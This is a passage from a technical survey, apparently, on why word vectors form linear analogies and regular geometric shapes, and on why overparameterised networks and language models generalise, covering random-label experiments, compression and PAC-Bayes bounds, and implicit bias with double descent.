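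Karkada and colleagues took about 30 word pairs with the same relation, such as "went" and "going", and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The differences shared one strong direction, with random-looking scatter around it. As they added patterns to the vectors, this direction first became clearer and then grew harder to distinguish from the scatter, yet the analogy test scores often stayed high. Longer vectors leave more space between words, so "Tokyo" can remain the nearest word to "Japan" + "Paris" − "France" even as the error grows. The analogies do reflect a real shared difference, but the test scores overstate their precision.

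Why should there be one? Most explanations start from an idea that Jeffrey Pennington and colleagues put forward in 2014 with GloVe, another method for learning word vectors. They suggested that for every word χ in the vocabulary,

P(χ|king) / P(χ|queen) ≈ P(χ|man) / P(χ|woman)

where P(χ|king) is the probability of finding χ near "king". The logarithm of the left side is PMI(χ,king) − PMI(χ,queen). The condition therefore holds exactly when the "king" row of the PMI table minus the "queen" row equals the "man" row minus the "woman" row. This turns the analogy into a claim about text, but it does not explain why text behaves this way, or why the relation survives when 10,000 columns shrink to 200 numbers.

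Sanjeev Arora and colleagues offered the first rigorous explanation in 2016. In their model, a hidden point wanders through space as text is written, and the words most likely to appear at each moment have vectors that point in the same direction as the hidden point. If the word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, their dot products match the PMI, and small departures from the ratio condition have little effect. But *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) cites experiments in which the vectors from word2vec are not evenly spread. An even spread would also make all the important eigenvalues of the PMI table equal, but they differ widely in the table computed from Wikipedia.

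Ethayarajh and colleagues do not assume the hidden point or the even spread. They define the shifted PMI of two words as PMI(x,y) + log P(x,y), which for the earlier example pair is 1.61 − 6.91 = −5.30. If the vectors reproduce the PMI table exactly and a few other conditions hold, the squared distance between two words is, up to scale, a constant minus their shifted PMI. The four words in an analogy form a parallelogram, whose opposite sides are equally long, so "king" and "queen" must have the same shifted PMI as "man" and "woman". The other two sides must also match, and the four words must lie in one plane.

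The theory implies that analogies should work best for relations whose word pairs all have about the same shifted PMI. Across 14 kinds of analogy, accuracy fell as the variance of the shifted PMI rose, with a correlation of −0.70. Accuracy was also lower for rare pairs. With vectors trained on Wikipedia, it was 95.4 per cent for analogies between common countries and their capitals, which typically occur together about 3,400 times, and 9.2 per cent for those between countries and their currencies, which typically occur together 19 times. The theory's weak point is its assumption that the vectors match the PMI table exactly, which word2vec never achieves. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the errors are small for frequent pairs, and their measurements support this.

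Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, object that the shifted PMI has no clear motivation and that equal opposite sides do not guarantee a parallelogram in more than two dimensions. The current version of the earlier paper partly meets the second objection by requiring the four words to lie in a plane. Their own explanation starts from paraphrase. "King" paraphrases "man" and "royal" together if the words found near "king" are distributed like the words found near both "man" and "royal". For the analogy to hold, the pair "man" and "queen" must paraphrase the pair "woman" and "king" in the same sense. They then prove that

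v_queen = v_king − v_man + v_woman + error

and write out the error in full. One part measures how far the two pairs are from being paraphrases. The rest measures how strongly the words within each pair depend on each other, and it largely cancels when both pairs have similar dependence. The shift by log k cancels too, because there are two words on each side.

This accounts for the error more carefully than the others do, although it assumes that the sums still hold after the compression into short vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues complain that it offers no systematic evidence that real analogies meet the condition, and the paper does work through only one example, "king" and "queen". The explanation also replaces the question of why the vectors form a parallelogram with an equally puzzling one, why "man" and "queen" together appear around the same words as "woman" and "king".

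*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why analogies appear. It describes each word by yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and male or female, and assumes that each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently of the others. The ratio P(i,j)/(P(i)P(j)) is then a product with one factor for each attribute. In the simplest case, the factor is 1 + s when two words agree on the attribute and 1 − s when they differ, where s measures the attribute's strength.

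Suppose s is 0.5 for royalty and 0.2 for gender, and let χ be "father", counted as male and not royal. Its ratio is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 with "king" and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 with "queen". With "man" it is 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8, and with "woman" it is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The royalty factor cancels when we divide, so 0.6/0.4 and 1.8/1.2 both equal 1.5. The same cancellation happens for every word χ, so the ratio condition holds exactly.

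The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so compression is no longer a problem. With d attributes, the PMI table can be built from at most d + 1 patterns, each tied directly to the attributes. Once the vectors are long enough to hold these patterns, every analogy is exact. The sum equals the vector for "queen", so the scoring does not need to exclude any words. The raw ratios also contain patterns for combinations of attributes, such as royal and male together, and these spoil the analogies as the vectors get longer.

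On Wikipedia, vectors built from the logarithm beat vectors built from the raw ratios. Korchinski and colleagues added 0.01 to each ratio before taking the logarithm, which keeps pairs that never occur together from producing enormous negative numbers. Because of this adjustment, their result does not contradict the score of 8.4 per cent for PMI.

The attribute model also explains why analogies survive when every sentence containing both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen", is removed from the training text, a surprising result that Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues reported in 2020. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the experiment on their Wikipedia counts by erasing the entries for the pairs in each kind of analogy, and accuracy hardly fell. In their model, "king" gets its gender from its relation to thousands of other words, such as "his" and "father", and "queen" is only one of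 them. With 12 attributes there are 4,096 possible words. Erasing all the pairs that differ only in gender changes the table's eigenvalues by at most around √4,096 = 64, while the important eigenvalues are of the order of 4,096.

Real vocabularies contain only a small part of the possible combinations of attributes, but this also matters little. The analogies remained excellent when Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15 per cent of the 4,096 words, which removes more than 97 per cent of the table, and added noise to the remaining entries. Of the four explanations, only this one both derives the analogies from a property of words and accounts for vectors of limited length. Its main assumption, that attributes act independently, is a simplification.

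Word counts are not the only source of parallel differences. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied networks trained on labelled objects with a shape and a colour. They measured the angle between the shape difference for red objects and the same difference for blue ones, as a score that is 1 when the two are parallel. In a two-layer network without bent curves, the final score is

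(1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

where ν compares the part of the data in which shape and colour interact with the part that depends on shape alone, for the inputs (x) and the targets (y). If both are 0.25, the score ends at 0.6, and if either is zero it ends at 1. The bent curves in ordinary networks make the differences less parallel. Removing them in Gemma 4, a language model from Google, made simple classifiers trained on its internal numbers generalise better.

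### Shapes inside larger models

Large language models train on whole passages, so counts of word pairs need not influence their internal representations. Researchers have found regular shapes in these representations, such as a circle for the months of the year and a smooth curve for historical years. Yet Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive these shapes from the same table M*.

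The key observation is that how often two months occur together depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. March and April have about the same entry in M* as August and September. Moving every month forward by one therefore leaves the table of months unchanged, and the patterns of any such table are waves: one cycle a year, two cycles a year, and so on. Since the entries fall off smoothly with distance, the slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue. It comes as a pair, cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12) for month m, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. If the entries fall exponentially, the wave with n cycles has a size of approximately

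a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ measures how slowly they fall. When σ = 1, which means that the entries shrink by a factor of e over half a year, the second wave is about half the size of the first.

Years do not repeat in a cycle, so the theory predicts that their vectors form an open curve with ripples. It also predicts that if a weighted sum of the r strongest patterns is used to estimate a year or a place on a map, the squared error should shrink in proportion to 1/r for years and 1/√r for places. The error for years did shrink at about this rate in word vectors trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. The curve for years had kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss the wars that those years differ from the others.

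Karkada and colleagues compared the theory with Gemma 2 2B, an older Google language model with two billion parameters. They gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded its internal numbers at the last word fragment. The months formed a circle and the years a curve, much as the theory predicted from Wikipedia counts alone. For 48 American states, the strongest patterns varied slowly across the map, as the theory implies if the names of nearby states appear together in text more often. EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns passages into vectors, gave a similar result.

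These comparisons are mostly visual. The theory correctly predicts the relative sizes of the waves in the word vectors, but usually not their absolute sizes, and the two constants for the map of the states were chosen by eye. Some of Gemma's patterns are also unrelated to meaning. Its strongest pattern for the states mostly separated names with two fragments, such as New York, from the rest. Years with the same final digits looked alike because Gemma splits numbers into digits.

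The removal experiment also works for months. In a vocabulary of 25,000 words, Karkada and colleagues erased every co-occurrence entry that paired one month with another, which removed the direct information about how months relate to each other. The months' vectors, of 1,000 numbers each, still formed a circle in the right order, because other words contain information about the season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, while the words "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

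*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) applies the same method to categories. WordNet, a hand-made dictionary database, arranges words in a tree from general to specific, such as "organism", "animal", "bird", "owl". Words closer together in the tree tend to occur together more often. On Wikipedia, the average entry in M* falls by a factor of about 3.4 with each step between the words. Nava and Wyart prove from this decay that the strongest pattern has the same sign throughout the tree, the next one separates the largest branches, such as plants from animals, and later ones make finer distinctions, such as birds from fish.

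Nava and Wyart tested this on many small trees of 15 words, with up to 5,000 trees for each starting word. Both word2vec vectors and the output vectors of Gemma 2B, an earlier model, matched the predicted patterns much better than they did after the words were shuffled. Other researchers had noticed that in Gemma the difference between a category and its parent is nearly at right angles to the parent. They had explained this as useful to the model, which could then change "bird" to "fish" without affecting "animal". But the vectors that Nava and Wyart computed from word counts alone show nearly the same right angles. The right angles may still be useful to the model, but their presence is not evidence that training produced them for that use.

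If these shapes come from pair counts, they should appear early in training, since pairs are the simplest statistics in text. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tracked the output vectors of Pythia, a family of models with published snapshots from throughout training. A simple classifier could first recognise word categories, such as nouns for animals, between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through training. This timing fits, though the experiment was not designed to test the idea.

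### What counts of word pairs leave out

The theory starts from a table of counts, so it cannot explain anything the table does not record. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same pairs at the same distances, so they add the same counts. Word2vec therefore cannot learn who bit whom, however much text it trains on. Semantic role labelling, where Collobert's network stayed furthest behind the older system, depends on this kind of information.

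Some failures do follow from the counts, such as the captioners' habit of adding a laptop to a picture of a cat.

Words with several senses cause a different problem, because each has only one row in the table. "May" is a month but also expresses possibility, so its vector falls off the circle of months. Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the circle from Wikipedia, and Nava and Wyart used only candidate words with a single sense. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect "open is to closed as high is to low" to fail for the same reason, since all four words have many senses and the theory applies to the total over all of them. Gemma represents "May" much better. When the prompt makes clear that it is a month, the circle of months improves from layer to layer.

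The theory represents the combined meaning of several words only by adding their vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the sum of two word vectors behaves like the vector of a word that is closer to the rarer of the two, so "the" + "apple" stays near "apple". They could not test this, because the sum is not an actual word and has no counts. Addition also ignores word order, as do the counts. A transformer can give "May" a different vector in every sentence. Explaining how it learns to do so requires a theory of how its attention layers train, and Nava and Wyart describe this as a challenge for the field.

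## Why the size of a network does not predict its errors

Word2vec has too few numbers to store its whole table of word pairs, but many neural networks are overparameterised, which means that they have more weights than they need to fit every training example. They could memorise the examples, yet larger networks usually make fewer errors on new data. Size also does not predict which network will fail. NLLB and M2M are about equally large, but only NLLB performed well on text with swapped letters.

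### Why classical guarantees need limited capacity

Suppose someone writes a rule for spotting spam before looking at any e-mails, then tests it on n e-mails drawn at random. By luck, the rule may do better on this sample than it would in general. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured rate by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). With 10,000 e-mails, the true rate exceeds the measured rate by more than 1.23 percentage points less than 5 per cent of the time.

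Training picks its rule after seeing the examples, which weakens the guarantee. With M rules to choose from, the chance that at least one of them looks better than it is by more than t can be M times as large. Setting M e^(−2nt²) equal to δ and solving for t gives a generalisation bound:

gap ≤ √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all M rules at once, including the one chosen in training. For a million rules, 10,000 e-mails and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 2.9 percentage points.

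Counting the functions a network can compute is not useful, because its weights can take so many values. Classical learning theory instead measures capacity, which is how freely a class of functions can label data. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size d of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. A straight line can split three points in a plane into any two groups, unless the points lie on one line. No set of four points allows this, so d = 3 for straight lines. With n training examples, the gap between the error on those examples and the expected error on new ones is then at most √(d ln n / n), up to a constant factor.

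Rademacher complexity uses random labels directly. Give each training example x_i a coin flip σ_i of +1 or −1, find the function h in the class that agrees best with the flips, and average over many rounds of flipping:

R = E[ max_h (1/n) Σ σ_i h(x_i) ]

R is near 0 for a class that can do no better than chance and 1 for a class that can match any set of flips. The gap is at most 2R plus a term that shrinks as n grows. Both measures give uniform convergence bounds, which limit the gap for every function in the class at once. These bounds are informative only if the class cannot fit arbitrary labels.

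### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether successful networks are limited in this way in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took the 50,000 small training photographs in CIFAR-10, which are sorted into ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. They trained standard image networks on these labels with the same settings as for the true labels. The random labels had no connection to the pictures, so there was no pattern to learn.

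The networks fitted the random labels anyway. A small version of Google's image network Inception, with 1,649,402 weights, classified 100 per cent of the randomly labelled training images correctly. Its test accuracy was 9.78 per cent, about what guessing gives with ten classes. When trained on the true labels, the same network also classified 100 per cent of the training images correctly, but its test accuracy was 85.75 per cent. Fitting the random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. Networks even fitted images whose pixels were pure noise.

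The result also held on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. Inception learned 95.20 per cent of the random labels, although nobody had tuned its settings for this task. With true labels, it scored 99.53 per cent on the training images and 59.80 per cent on the test images.

For such networks R is close to 1, so the Rademacher bound allows a gap of about 2. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous and guarantees no more than random guessing would. The VC dimension fails for the same reason. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why supposing that training reaches only a small, simple part of the class does not fix the classical account. If that were true, the networks would have had high training error on the random labels.

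Engineers often add regularisers, which discourage complicated solutions. One penalises large weights, and another trains on randomly cropped copies of the images. The small Inception scored 89.05 per cent on the CIFAR-10 test with both, only about three points more than with neither. On ImageNet, Inception still fitted 91.18 per cent of the random labels when trained with a weight penalty and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Regularisers help, but they do not explain why the network generalises.

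A network does not have to be large to fit arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels to any n distinct examples of d numbers each. The first layer projects the examples onto a line, in some order x_1 < x_2 < … < x_n. Unit j outputs max(x − b_j, 0), with its threshold b_j just below x_j, so it outputs zero for every earlier example. The output weights can then be set in order. The first gives example 1 its label, the second corrects example 2 without changing the output for example 1, and so on. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, each cropped to 2,352 numbers, this takes 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception has.

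### Measuring the weights instead of counting them

A network that can fit random labels may still learn a simple function when it trains on real ones. After 2016, many researchers looked for a property of the trained weights that would measure this simplicity, and used it to derive bounds on the network's error on new data. Most combined norms, which measure the size of the weights, with the margin, which is how far the correct class's score exceeds the highest wrong one. If a network's layers cannot stretch their inputs much and its margins are wide, small changes to the input cannot change its answers, and its effective capacity is lower than its weight count suggests.

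In typical bounds of this kind, the gap is at most about

(B L √H / (γ √n)) × ‖W_1‖ × … × ‖W_L‖ × dist

where B is the largest input length, L the number of layers, H their width and γ the margin. Each ‖W_k‖ is the most that layer k can stretch its input, and dist measures how far the weights moved from their random starting values. The product makes the bound very large for deep networks. Five layers that each stretch by up to 3 multiply it by 243.

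A bound that is too large could still be useful if it rose and fell with the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether these bounds shrink with more data, as test error does. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on handwritten digits, adjusting the weights after each image, and stopped when 99 per cent of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell in proportion to n^−0.43, while the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data cut the error by a factor of 2.7 and made the bounds nearly five times larger. The bounds grew because of the norms. The product of the layers' stretches grew in proportion to n, which more than cancels the √n in the bounds' denominator.

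The bounds improved when each training step used a larger batch of images, so they do not always grow. But the networks generalise well with both smaller and larger batches, so a satisfactory explanation should not depend on batch size in this way.

### The flipped-noise example

Nagarajan and Kolter then showed that choosing better norms cannot always solve the problem. Their simplest example is a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers. Each input has a few entries that carry the label y, which is +1 or −1, and a very large number D of entries that contain only random noise. The label part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector with squared length 1/n, and the noise part z has squared length about 32.

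The classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one training step on the n examples. The label part of its weights becomes 2nu, and the noise part becomes the sum of y_i z_i over all training examples. One can work out its output on three kinds of input:

| Input | From the label part | From the noise part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4y | near 0 | about 4y |
| Training example | 4y | about 32y | about 36y |
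| Training example with its noise flipped | 4y | about −32y | about −28y |

An output with the same sign as y is correct. On a new example, the stored noise hardly matters, because random vectors with very many entries are nearly at right angles to each other. With 100 training examples and a million noise entries, the noise typically adds or subtracts only about 0.3, compared with a signal of 4. The classifier therefore gets almost every new example right. However, it gets every training example wrong if the sign of that example's noise is reversed.

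Noise is equally likely to point in either direction, so the flipped dataset is as probable as the original. The classifier has 100 per cent error on it, although its true error is close to zero. A uniform convergence bound must hold on nearly all samples for every function in the class at once, and it can exclude a sample only by excluding it for every function. The bound must therefore allow for a gap of nearly 1 between the error on a sample and the true error. This remains true even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces and that have almost no test error, so using a better norm to restrict the class cannot help.

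They found the same effect in a real network with 100,000 hidden units. It learned to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points.

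The argument covers two-sided bounds, which limit how far the sample error can be from the true error in either direction. Almost all known methods give such bounds. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that the argument does not rule out uniform convergence for networks trained with a weight penalty. The argument also does not contradict the classical theorem that a problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds for it. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the theorem concerns learning under every possible distribution of data, while the puzzle concerns one training method on one distribution.

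In the linear example, someone could set the noise weights to zero. The trimmed classifier has few weights, low test error and a good bound, but the bound cannot extend to the original classifier.

### Describing a network in few bits

Compression bounds are built on such simplified networks, and they have survived the random-label test. They start from the same formula as before but treat the M functions unequally. Before seeing the data, choose a code that assigns each function a description in bits, with no description forming the start of another. Then give a function whose description takes K bits a share δ × 2^−K of the allowed chance of failure. The shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every function satisfies

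gap ≤ √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that giving all functions equal shares of the probability brings back the textbook bound. If simple functions get larger shares, their bounds stay small even when the class also contains functions that fit any labels.

Suppose a trained classifier has a description of a million bits and its training set had 100 million examples. With δ = 0.05, the gap is at most √(693,150 / 200,000,000), or about 0.06. Now suppose the labels are random and binary. A function that reproduces all n labels needs a description of about n bits, because random bits do not compress. With K = n, the bound is √(ln 2 / 2), or about 0.59, which is vacuous because guessing gives an error of 0.5.

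The description has to be far shorter than the network's file. The small Inception's file takes about 53 million bits at the usual 32 bits per weight, or roughly a thousand bits per CIFAR-10 image, which gives a gap of 19 in the formula. Researchers therefore train networks to be compressible, for instance by controlling all the weights with a small number of adjustable values. By 2022 this approach had produced a guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that a network with millions of weights makes errors on at most 16.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 images.

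PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, extend the idea from one function to a distribution Q of functions that do well. They replace K ln 2 with KL(Q‖P), which measures how much Q differs from a distribution P fixed before training. If a billion settings of the weights work equally well, the description doesn't have to specify one of them, so it is about 30 bits shorter.

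### Bounds for language models

Text complicates this, because the formula assumes independent examples and the words of a document depend on one another. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treated each whole document as one example. They also mixed a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions, since the loss could otherwise be infinite. For networks with the design of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, they proved that the average loss on new documents is at most 12.12 bits per word fragment, compared with 15.62 bits for uniform guessing. This means the model gives the correct fragment a typical probability of at least 1 in 4,500, compared with 1 in 50,000 for guessing.

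This was the first non-vacuous bound for a large language model, but it required severe compression. The compressed model had a measured loss of 10.53 bits, compared with 4.35 for the same design trained normally, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. The bound for the normally trained model was 70.76 bits, which is vacuous.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts word fragments instead of documents as examples. Its proof allows each fragment to depend on everything before it. This makes n much larger, reaching 1.2 trillion in the largest collection. With so many examples, the bounds allow much longer model descriptions and cover models that people actually used. The only compression was rounding the finished weights to a few bits each.

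| Model | Weights | Bound on loss (bits per fragment) | Bound on wrong first guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, heavily compressed (Lotfi and colleagues, 2023) | 124 million | 12.12 | 96.41% |
| GPT-2 design, heavily compressed (2023) | 849 million | 12.01 | 96.51% |
| GPT-2, rounded weights (Lotfi and colleagues, 2024) | 124 million | 7.61 | 74.82% |
| GPT-2, rounded weights (2024) | 774 million | 10.47 | 89.50% |
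| LLaMA 2, rounded weights (2024) | 7 billion | 4.28 | 47.50% |
| LLaMA 2, rounded weights (2024) | 70 billion | 6.39 | 58.26% |

Guessing tokens uniformly at random gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token for the GPT-2 models and 14.97 for Meta's LLaMA 2 models, and is wrong 99.99 per cent of the time.

The bounds for the rounded models get worse with size, although the larger models predict text better. At two bits per weight, the LLaMA 2 model with 70 billion weights takes 140 billion bits to describe, or about 0.12 bits for each fragment of text. The K-bit formula then gives a gap of about 20 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the model with 7 billion weights. The penalty still grows with the number of weights because rounding reduces every weight to the same number of bits, regardless of how much information it gained in training.

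The 2024 bounds reflect more than simple statistics. A model that predicts each fragment only from the one before it, using stored pair counts, has a bound of 10.5 bits. Using the two previous fragments worsens the bound to 15.3 bits because the table of counts takes so many bits to store. GPT-2 small has a bound of 7.9 bits when given four earlier fragments and 7.6 bits when given 1,024.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, proved a bound whose main term is proportional to the description length per fragment instead of its square root. When that length is 0.01, its square root is ten times larger. For a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments, three bits per weight and 20 fragments of training text per weight, the gap is at most about 2.6 bits, on top of a training loss of about 2.9. Guessing would give a loss of 15.6.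 They also evaluated the bound for Pythia models with up to several billion weights, and both the bound and the measured loss improved with size. The description length per fragment stayed fixed because every model had four bits per weight, so the improvement in the bound came from its smaller terms and the lower training loss.

In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) described a network by how to train it instead of listing its weights, so the length of the description was no longer tied to the number of weights. Two copies of a student network start from the same weights and share the same random numbers, so both can generate an identical numbered list of candidate texts. A teacher network, trained on real text, selects a candidate from the list, and both copies train on it. The description records only the candidate's number. If the student already predicts text much as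 the teacher does, one of the first candidates will be suitable, and its number takes very few bits to record. In general, a step takes about KL(Q‖P) bits, where Q and P here are the teacher's and the student's predictions.

For models trained on 20 fragments per weight, the description takes about one bit per weight, and less as the models grow. The resulting bounds, for models with up to billions of weights, are tighter than four-bit rounding would give even if rounding lost no accuracy. Larger models also needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss. When a network was trained repeatedly on the same 100 million fragments, the bound was lowest after about one pass and then rose while the training loss kept falling, as one would expect if the network were starting to memorise. By this measure, a network can learn more from text than from images, and very little from random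 strings.

However, the description produces the student, not the teacher that trained on real text. Qiu and colleagues also calculated the description's length without producing the description, because choosing the candidates would take far too long.

### From next words to tasks

The bounds based on fragments limit a narrower quantity than the error on new text. They limit the average loss when the next fragment is drawn afresh after each passage in the training data. Lotfi and colleagues state that the guarantee does not cover passages the model has not seen. A low loss on these fragments is still hard to achieve by memorising the training data, because many different words can follow most passages.

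To show that this quantity matters for tasks, they estimated it for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 97.9 per cent correlation with the models' average accuracy on other tests. But the models belong to one family and improve at nearly everything as they grow, so almost any measure of quality would correlate strongly with their accuracy.

An average over all text can also hide a complete failure at a task. If one fragment in a thousand is the answer to a sum, a model could get every sum wrong while its overall error rate rose by at most 0.1 percentage points. The bounds are much too loose to reflect such a small change. They are even less able to predict errors on misspelt text or unfamiliar subjects, because such text differs in distribution from the training data. The chat versions of LLaMA 2 had worse bounds than the originals, though they were trained to be more useful in dialogue.

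Some recent work bounds performance on the task itself. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) bounds the reward of models that generate whole answers and are trained with a reward for correct ones. Since the model before this training is fixed, the description need only cover the change in its weights. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) keeps the weights fixed and bounds the choice of prompt, the instruction given to the model. A prompt of ten fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes at most about 156 bits to describe, however large the model is. By the K-bit formula, 1,000 examples then limit the gap to 0.24, and a better code for likely prompts lowers this further. Both bounds take the pretrained model as given, so they do not explain its abilities.

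### Does existing theory already cover deep learning?

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author of all four studies of next-word bounds, thinks the puzzle has been overstated. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* he argues that PAC-Bayes and the K-bit bound, both decades old, already account for networks that fit noise and still generalise. Zhang and colleagues had concluded that nobody had found a precise measure by which these enormous networks are simple. Wilson proposes compressed size, which is small for a network trained on real labels and necessarily large for one that has memorised random labels.

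Wilson also shows that other kinds of model behave the same way. He fits data with a polynomial that has terms up to x^150 and penalises each term more heavily than the one before. The polynomial fits simple data with a sensible curve, relying on its low-order terms, but it can also use its high-order terms to pass through every point of pure noise. A Gaussian process, an older method that predicts from a similarity measure between examples, reproduces the results of the CIFAR-10 experiments in which only some of the labels are random. It fits all the labels, and its test accuracy declines gradually as more of them are random. Wilson shows that double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as a model grows, also occurs in models other than neural networks.

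The polynomial shows that fitting noise need not ruin a model. It is less helpful for understanding neural networks, because Wilson wrote the preference for simple curves into the polynomial himself, whereas nobody writes such a preference into a network. The bounds do not supply one either. They hold for any method of choosing the weights, including a lucky guess, so they cannot distinguish a training method that finds compressible solutions from one that does not. Computing a bound requires training the network, compressing it and measuring its training error, so the bound can certify a good solution after training has found it but cannot be used to predict that training will find one.

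Finzi and colleagues concede much of this, writing that their argument from the training curve gives evidence that a model contains little information but falls short of explaining why. Another problem is that the good bounds for language models apply to rounded or retrained versions rather than the originals. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous for the original classifiers in their examples. Wilson replies that compressed versions often perform nearly as well as the originals, so their existence is evidence about the originals too. This is a fair reply for models with weights rounded to four bits, but much less so for the 2023 model that lost six bits per fragment when compressed.

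Wilson considers it an open question why larger networks end up with more compressible solutions. He suggests that as a network grows, the weight settings that fit the data in a simple way come to outnumber those that fit it in a complicated way, so training is more likely to reach a simple one.

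## Which of the many fitting solutions training selects

Compression bounds do not explain why training finds good solutions. An overparameterised network has infinitely many weight settings that fit its training examples, and some of them fail on all other examples. Something in the network or its training must favour the good ones.

### Two weights and one example

A model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ can fit one training example, x = (1, 2) with label 5, using many different weights. The weights (1, 2) fit because 1 + 4 = 5. So do (5, 0), (3, 1) and every other point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5.

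With the loss ½(w·x − 5)², the gradient is (w·x − 5)x, a multiple of the example x = (1, 2). Every training step therefore moves the weights along the direction (1, 2), and weights that start at zero stay multiples of (1, 2). With a step size of 0.1, they go to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), and approach (1, 2), the only multiple that fits.

The solution (1, 2) is also the shortest one that fits. Every fitting solution has the form (1, 2) + t(2, −1), and the two directions are at right angles, so its squared length is 5 + 5t². For (5, 0), t is 2 and the squared length is 25. The argument extends to any number of examples. Each gradient is a linear combination of the training examples, so weights that start at zero remain one, and gradient descent ends at the fitting solution with the smallest norm. That solution has no component perpendicular to all the training examples.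 On the new input (2, −1), the weights (1, 2) predict 0, while (5, 0) predicts 10.

The loss contains no term for the length of the weights, so the preference for short weights comes from the training algorithm. Vardi's survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses the term implicit bias for this kind of preference. It depends on choices that look harmless, such as the starting weights. The weights (4, −2) also predict 0 for the training example, and gradient descent that starts there takes the same steps and ends at (5, 0).

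Rewriting the model can change the result as well. Suppose we store each weight as a square, w = u², and train u. The gradient for u contains a factor of u, so each weight grows exponentially at a rate proportional to its feature, and the rate for w₂ is twice the rate for w₁. If both weights start at one millionth, training with tiny steps ends near (0.002, 2.499). This is almost (0, 2.5), the fitting solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which uses only the second feature.

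### Why the error can fall twice

Least-norm solutions help explain double descent. If the label in the example is wrong by e, the least-norm weights are wrong by e divided by the length of x. With a single feature of 0.1, a label error of 1 moves the weight by 10. With 100 features of typical size 1, x has a length of about 10, so the same label error moves the weights by only about 0.1 in total.

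For least squares with independent, normally distributed features, statisticians can calculate the average test error exactly. Let n be the number of examples, p the number of features, and σ² the variance of the label noise. Fitting the noise adds

σ²p / (n − p − 1) if p < n − 1, and σ²n / (p − n − 1) if p > n + 1

to the squared error on new examples. Once p exceeds n, the least-norm solution also loses a share 1 − n/p of the signal, because n examples cover only n of the p directions. The table takes 100 examples, noise of variance 1 and a signal of variance 1 that lies entirely in the first ten features.

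| Features | Error from noise | Error from lost signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 98 | 98.0 | 0 | 98.0 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.09 | 11.2 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 |

Test error peaks when the number of features is about equal to the number of examples. Essentially only one solution fits the training data there, and it has to bend sharply to pass through the noise. With more features, more solutions fit, and the one with the smallest norm bends less sharply.

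In this example, the error in the second descent never falls back to that of the ten-feature model. A large model that throws away 90 per cent of the signal is no better than one that always predicts zero. So selecting the least-norm solution does not by itself explain why large networks do so well.

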